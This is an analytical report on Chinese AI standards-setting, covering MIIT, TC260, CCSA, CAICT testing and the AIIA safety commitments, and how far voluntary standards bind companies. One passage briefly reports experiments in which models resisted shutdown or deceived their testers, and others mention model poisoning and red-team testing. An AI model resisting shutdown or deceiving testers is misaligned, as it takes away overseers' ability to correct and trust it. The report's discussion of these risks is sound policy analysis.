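In their 2025 article, Sheehan and Singer take a more cautious position than the one Colville attacks. They write that control over politically sensitive content has been the "core driver" of China's binding AI rules, and they don't expect this emphasis to change, but they see growing concern about misuse and loss of control alongside it. A speaker on ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* similarly says that the Chinese government has raised these risks but hasn't made up its mind about them. The concern has grown since. In September 2026, AI Safety in China reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the combination of AI with biology.

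Analysts disagree mainly about whether TC260's frameworks predict its standards. Sheehan and Singer think they do. TC260 drafted a plan for standards four months after the first framework, and ten days after the second it invited organisations to help write a standard on grading risks. But the finished standards they mention are about labelling AI-generated content, and the only passage on frontier risks known to have been in a preparatory text for a standard was gone by the next draft. The frameworks are good evidence of what Chinese experts and officials worry about. Until a standard includes a test for one of those worries, Concordia AI's description of the 2025 standards as focused on current harms remains the better guide to what companies have to measure.

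The grading method is the most relevant part of Sheehan and Singer's article for CCSA, because TC260 wants the regulators of individual industries, including MIIT, to adapt it. If MIIT does so for telecoms, TC602 would be a natural place for the early work. When version 3.0 came out, Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance described a similar route, in which industry bodies can bring users and security companies together to write association standards, and even sector and national ones. He was speaking about industry organisations in general, and CCSA has not announced such a project.

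## Standards as industrial policy, and how far they bind companies

If MIIT ever asks CCSA to help grade the risks of AI in telecoms, the work will become part of a standards programme that the ministry runs mainly to build up industry. Officials are open about that purpose, but it is much harder to find out whether the standards change what companies do.

### What the ministry wants from standards

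The stated goal of the 2024 national guidelines, issued by MIIT and three other agencies, is to seize "the development opportunities in the AI industry". The agencies set three targets for 2026, none of which concerns safety: more than 50 new national and sector standards, over 1,000 companies promoting and applying standards, and Chinese participation in at least 20 international standards.

The guidelines sort AI standards into seven parts and put safety and governance last. The order is weak evidence of low priority, because the list runs from terminology through chips, models and products to uses in industry, and a drafter could sensibly put a subject that affects all of them at the end. The number of headings is slightly stronger evidence. Safety and governance has two, while key technologies such as machine learning have twelve. The two cover the security of data and models, content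 labels, robustness, explainability, fairness and ethics review, but not loss of control or help with weapons.

MIIT officials have since described their priorities in much the same way. At AIIA's Wuhan meeting in April 2026, Du Guangda of the ministry's science and technology department listed five: wider use of AI in industry, stronger computing power and models, a better industrial ecosystem, safety governance, and international cooperation. Manufacturing was to be the "main battlefield". A few months earlier, according to SESEC, the ministry's chief engineer, Xie Shaofeng, had told MIIT/TC1 to use its standards to drive growth in the AI industry and to work in a way that was "fast, superior, and strong". Speed suits a ministry that wants products on the market, but it suits frontier safety less well because nobody yet knows how to measure some of the dangers.

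SESEC expects AIIA to help raise the status of sector standards as "strategic tools" for developing China's AI industry. SESEC has a reason to notice the industrial purpose of these standards first, because its European backers may have to compete with companies that benefit from them, but the officials' own statements support its reading.

The case against CCSA itself is mostly indirect. TC602 does early work for a committee with these instructions, and CCSA's chairman advises that committee. The association's 2024 batch of standards, which includes guides for cement works and advertisers, fits the same pattern.

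### What the official counts leave out

In August 2026 an MIIT vice minister, Xin Guobin, said that China had formulated nearly 200 key AI standards. Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026) gives no breakdown by subject or rank, so a mandatory national standard and a voluntary one on digital humans might each count as one. Xin was presumably using a narrow definition, since MIIT/TC1 already had more than 200 domestic standards in its database in December 2025.

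The other official figure comes from the State Administration for Market Regulation, which oversees national standards, rather than MIIT. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) divides the 78 into 29 on common subjects, including data governance and "security and trustworthiness", and 49, almost two thirds, on uses such as smart cities and manufacturing. The regulator also mentioned a guideline, drawn up with other countries, on generative AI risks such as deepfakes and the "poisoning" of models, which usually means corrupting their training data.

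The regulator did not say how many of the 78 standards are finished rather than still in development, or how many foreign companies use them. Neither count gives CCSA's share.

### The reply that safety helps industry

Chinese officials see safety and growth as compatible. According to AI Safety in China, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared safety at Davos in January 2025 to a car's brakes, without which a driver cannot accelerate with confidence. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2025), a report on AI safety governance published in January 2026, similarly presents safety as something to build into the "flywheel" of development.

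The ministry has taken concrete steps on this. MIIT/TC1 published its guide to safety standards in July 2025, four months after the draft. CAICT is leading work on a sector standard for how companies manage AI risk, with requirements for their organisation, procedures and controls. In April 2026, MIIT and nine other institutions issued final measures on AI ethics review.

The officials' argument works well when a product's failure would hurt the customer. A bank won't want an AI agent that leaks its clients' data, so a standard that prevents leaks helps the developer sell the agent. The argument is weaker when the harm falls on people who never bought the product, or when the only reliable precaution is to delay a model. In those cases the goals conflict, and the guidelines contain no rule for deciding which takes priority.

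CAICT's report gives more weight to the problems of AI customers. It describes experiments in which models resisted shutdown or deceived testers, but it also welcomes a worldwide shift of attention from broad risks to those that hold back industrial use of AI. A risk that doesn't deter buyers could easily get little attention under that approach.

### How a voluntary standard can bind

A company can lawfully ignore a recommended sector standard or a CCSA association standard, but it may lose a customer or be unable to launch a product as a result.

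Companies face the strongest pressure to follow a standard when a regulator relies on it. TC260's February 2024 guidance on generative AI was a technical document, not a mandatory standard, but it fed into the process for registering models. Concordia AI's *2024 in Review* (2025) reports that regulators must get access to a model before its release to check its performance, and that both provincial and national authorities must approve it. A company that disregards the guidance may therefore be unable to launch its service. No similar approval is known to depend on an AI standard from TC602 or MIIT/TC1.

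Procurement can also bind companies to a standard. If a large telecoms operator wrote an AI standard into its contracts, every supplier that wanted the business would have to meet it. CCSA would be well placed to encourage this, because operators and equipment makers both belong to it. But SESEC's accounts of the Wuhan meeting and of MIIT/TC1's December meeting mention no such contracts.

The evidence for testing is better. CAICT ran its 2025 tests of embodied AI before the ministry had published the standard behind them. The tests covered nine real-world scenarios and seven types of robot body. By the end of that year, the standard had also become the basis of a project at the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecoms. It is a good example of a voluntary standard from MIIT's side affecting companies early, though it was a general benchmark for robots rather than a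 safety standard. CCSA's database certificates work in a similar way.

Elmgren and Guest, in *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, judge that companies probably take CAICT's tests largely because a good score helps them show customers the quality of their products. They cite a March 2024 article, headlined "Highest Level!", about Baidu's cloud business passing a CAICT assessment. That assessment covered how models manage knowledge, which is more a selling point than a safety matter.

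The same motive may not work as well for safety. CAICT invites companies to register for its safety tests, as ChinAI reported, so a company that expects to do badly can decline. CAICT has also usually published results without naming the companies, according to AI Safety in China. A company that does well may be able to advertise its score, but customers can't tell which companies did badly.

The published results for 2025 covered only hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and the security of coding models. Customers care about both, but companies would find it harder to advertise results on a model's willingness to deceive its testers. CAICT concedes that the industry has no agreed system of safety tests and that results from different testers are hard to compare. Until that changes, a buyer can't learn much from a certificate without knowing exactly what the tester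 did.

### The AIIA safety commitments

Seventeen companies signed AIIA's safety commitments on 24 December 2024, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, DeepSeek, Zhipu, ByteDance's cloud company, China Mobile and an AI subsidiary of China Telecom. CAICT drafted the text. It can use the commitments, which are not a standard, to learn what companies will accept in the standards it helps to write.

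The English text of the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) has six parts. The companies promised to:

1. set up safety teams under a named leader, and manage risk throughout a system's life;
2. test models before releasing or updating them, including by having specialists attack them;
3. protect training data and users' data;
4. monitor their hardware and software for weaknesses and prepare for emergencies;
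5. publish their safety measures and the limits of their models;
6. study the safety of new uses, including "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots.

A company could keep all six promises and still release a dangerous model. The first promise is to define "realistic safety risk baselines", but each company chooses its own, and the text doesn't require it to stop if a test goes badly. The commitments that mostly Western companies made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 emphasize such limits more. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, suggests that China left out "redlines" because the government wanted to look welcoming to AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies, and if he is right, industrial policy contributed to the most important gap in the text.

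Singer nevertheless thinks the commitments could become more binding. MIIT backs CAICT and guides AIIA, and he argues that AIIA's earlier recommendations and joint pledge, from 2019 and 2020, laid the foundation for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. This is a useful precedent, but only one, and the authorities may have had separate reasons to regulate both subjects. CAICT's planned risk management standard is another possible route, since its organisational and procedural requirements overlap heavily with the first commitment.

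CAICT followed up by asking the signatories to send details by 15 March 2025, including how they organised their safety teams and what data they used to evaluate safety. In July, 18 companies disclosed 43 examples of their practices, such as methods for attacking their own models and plans for emergencies. By the time of CAICT's January 2026 report, the number of signatories had grown to 22.

The companies disclosed 43 examples, or about 2.4 each, for six promises. CAICT describes these as typical practices, not a full account, so companies may have done more than they disclosed. But CAICT lists testing as a future way to verify the disclosures, which suggests that nobody had checked them systematically, so companies may also have done less. The disclosures show at most that many companies were willing to describe their safety work in public.

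DeepSeek's absence from the follow-up commitments of July 2025 is poor evidence that it had abandoned its promises, because the new text was launched by the members of the China AI Safety and Development Association, which are research institutions and think tanks. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025), a commentary on the association, made the best-known criticism of this "second round" when it noted that DeepSeek and other important companies were missing. CAICT presented the text with Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and another think tank, according to a CAICT announcement republished by Secrss (2025), a Chinese cybersecurity news site. The new version added international cooperation and more on preventing misuse in high-risk areas. CAICT said it would work with the companies that had signed to put the text into practice through disclosure and testing.

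The commentary's more damaging point is that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them by October 2025. Compliance elsewhere was patchy too, so this is partly a weakness of voluntary promises in general. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the American non-profit Future of Life Institute, gave failing grades to DeepSeek, the French company Mistral and the American company xAI. The index doesn't measure compliance with AIIA's text, but xAI failed despite having signed the stricter Seoul commitments.

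AIIA has continued to collect signatures, with thirteen companies signing a separate set of commitments on AI agents in February 2026. In October, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that ByteDance had a new safety department. That fits the first promise, but the department came almost two years after ByteDance's cloud company signed and may have had other causes.

### Doubts about compliance and publication

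CSET wrote in December 2025 that it was unclear how far Chinese companies would follow TC260's generative AI safety standards while rushing to develop new models. The registration process backs those standards, so the doubt should be greater for voluntary documents from CCSA or MIIT/TC1, which have no such backing.

CAICT found that short-video platforms still carried a great deal of unlabelled AI content despite rules on labelling it, and blamed inaccurate detection and the cost of computing power. Companies can fall short of a requirement without wanting to evade it, because they lack a cheap way to meet it. Requirements on deception or loss of control would probably be even harder to meet, because there is little agreement on how to test for them.

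CSET also complained that TC260 had become less open and often withheld the full text of new safety standards for months. TC260 completed its main generative AI standard in April 2025 and published it two months later. By 19 December, CSET had still not found the final text of the two companion standards on training data and data labelling. The complaint also fits CCSA's 2024 notice. The companies concerned can presumably get the texts they need, but outside analysts often cannot, which leaves them unable to check whether a company meets the standard.
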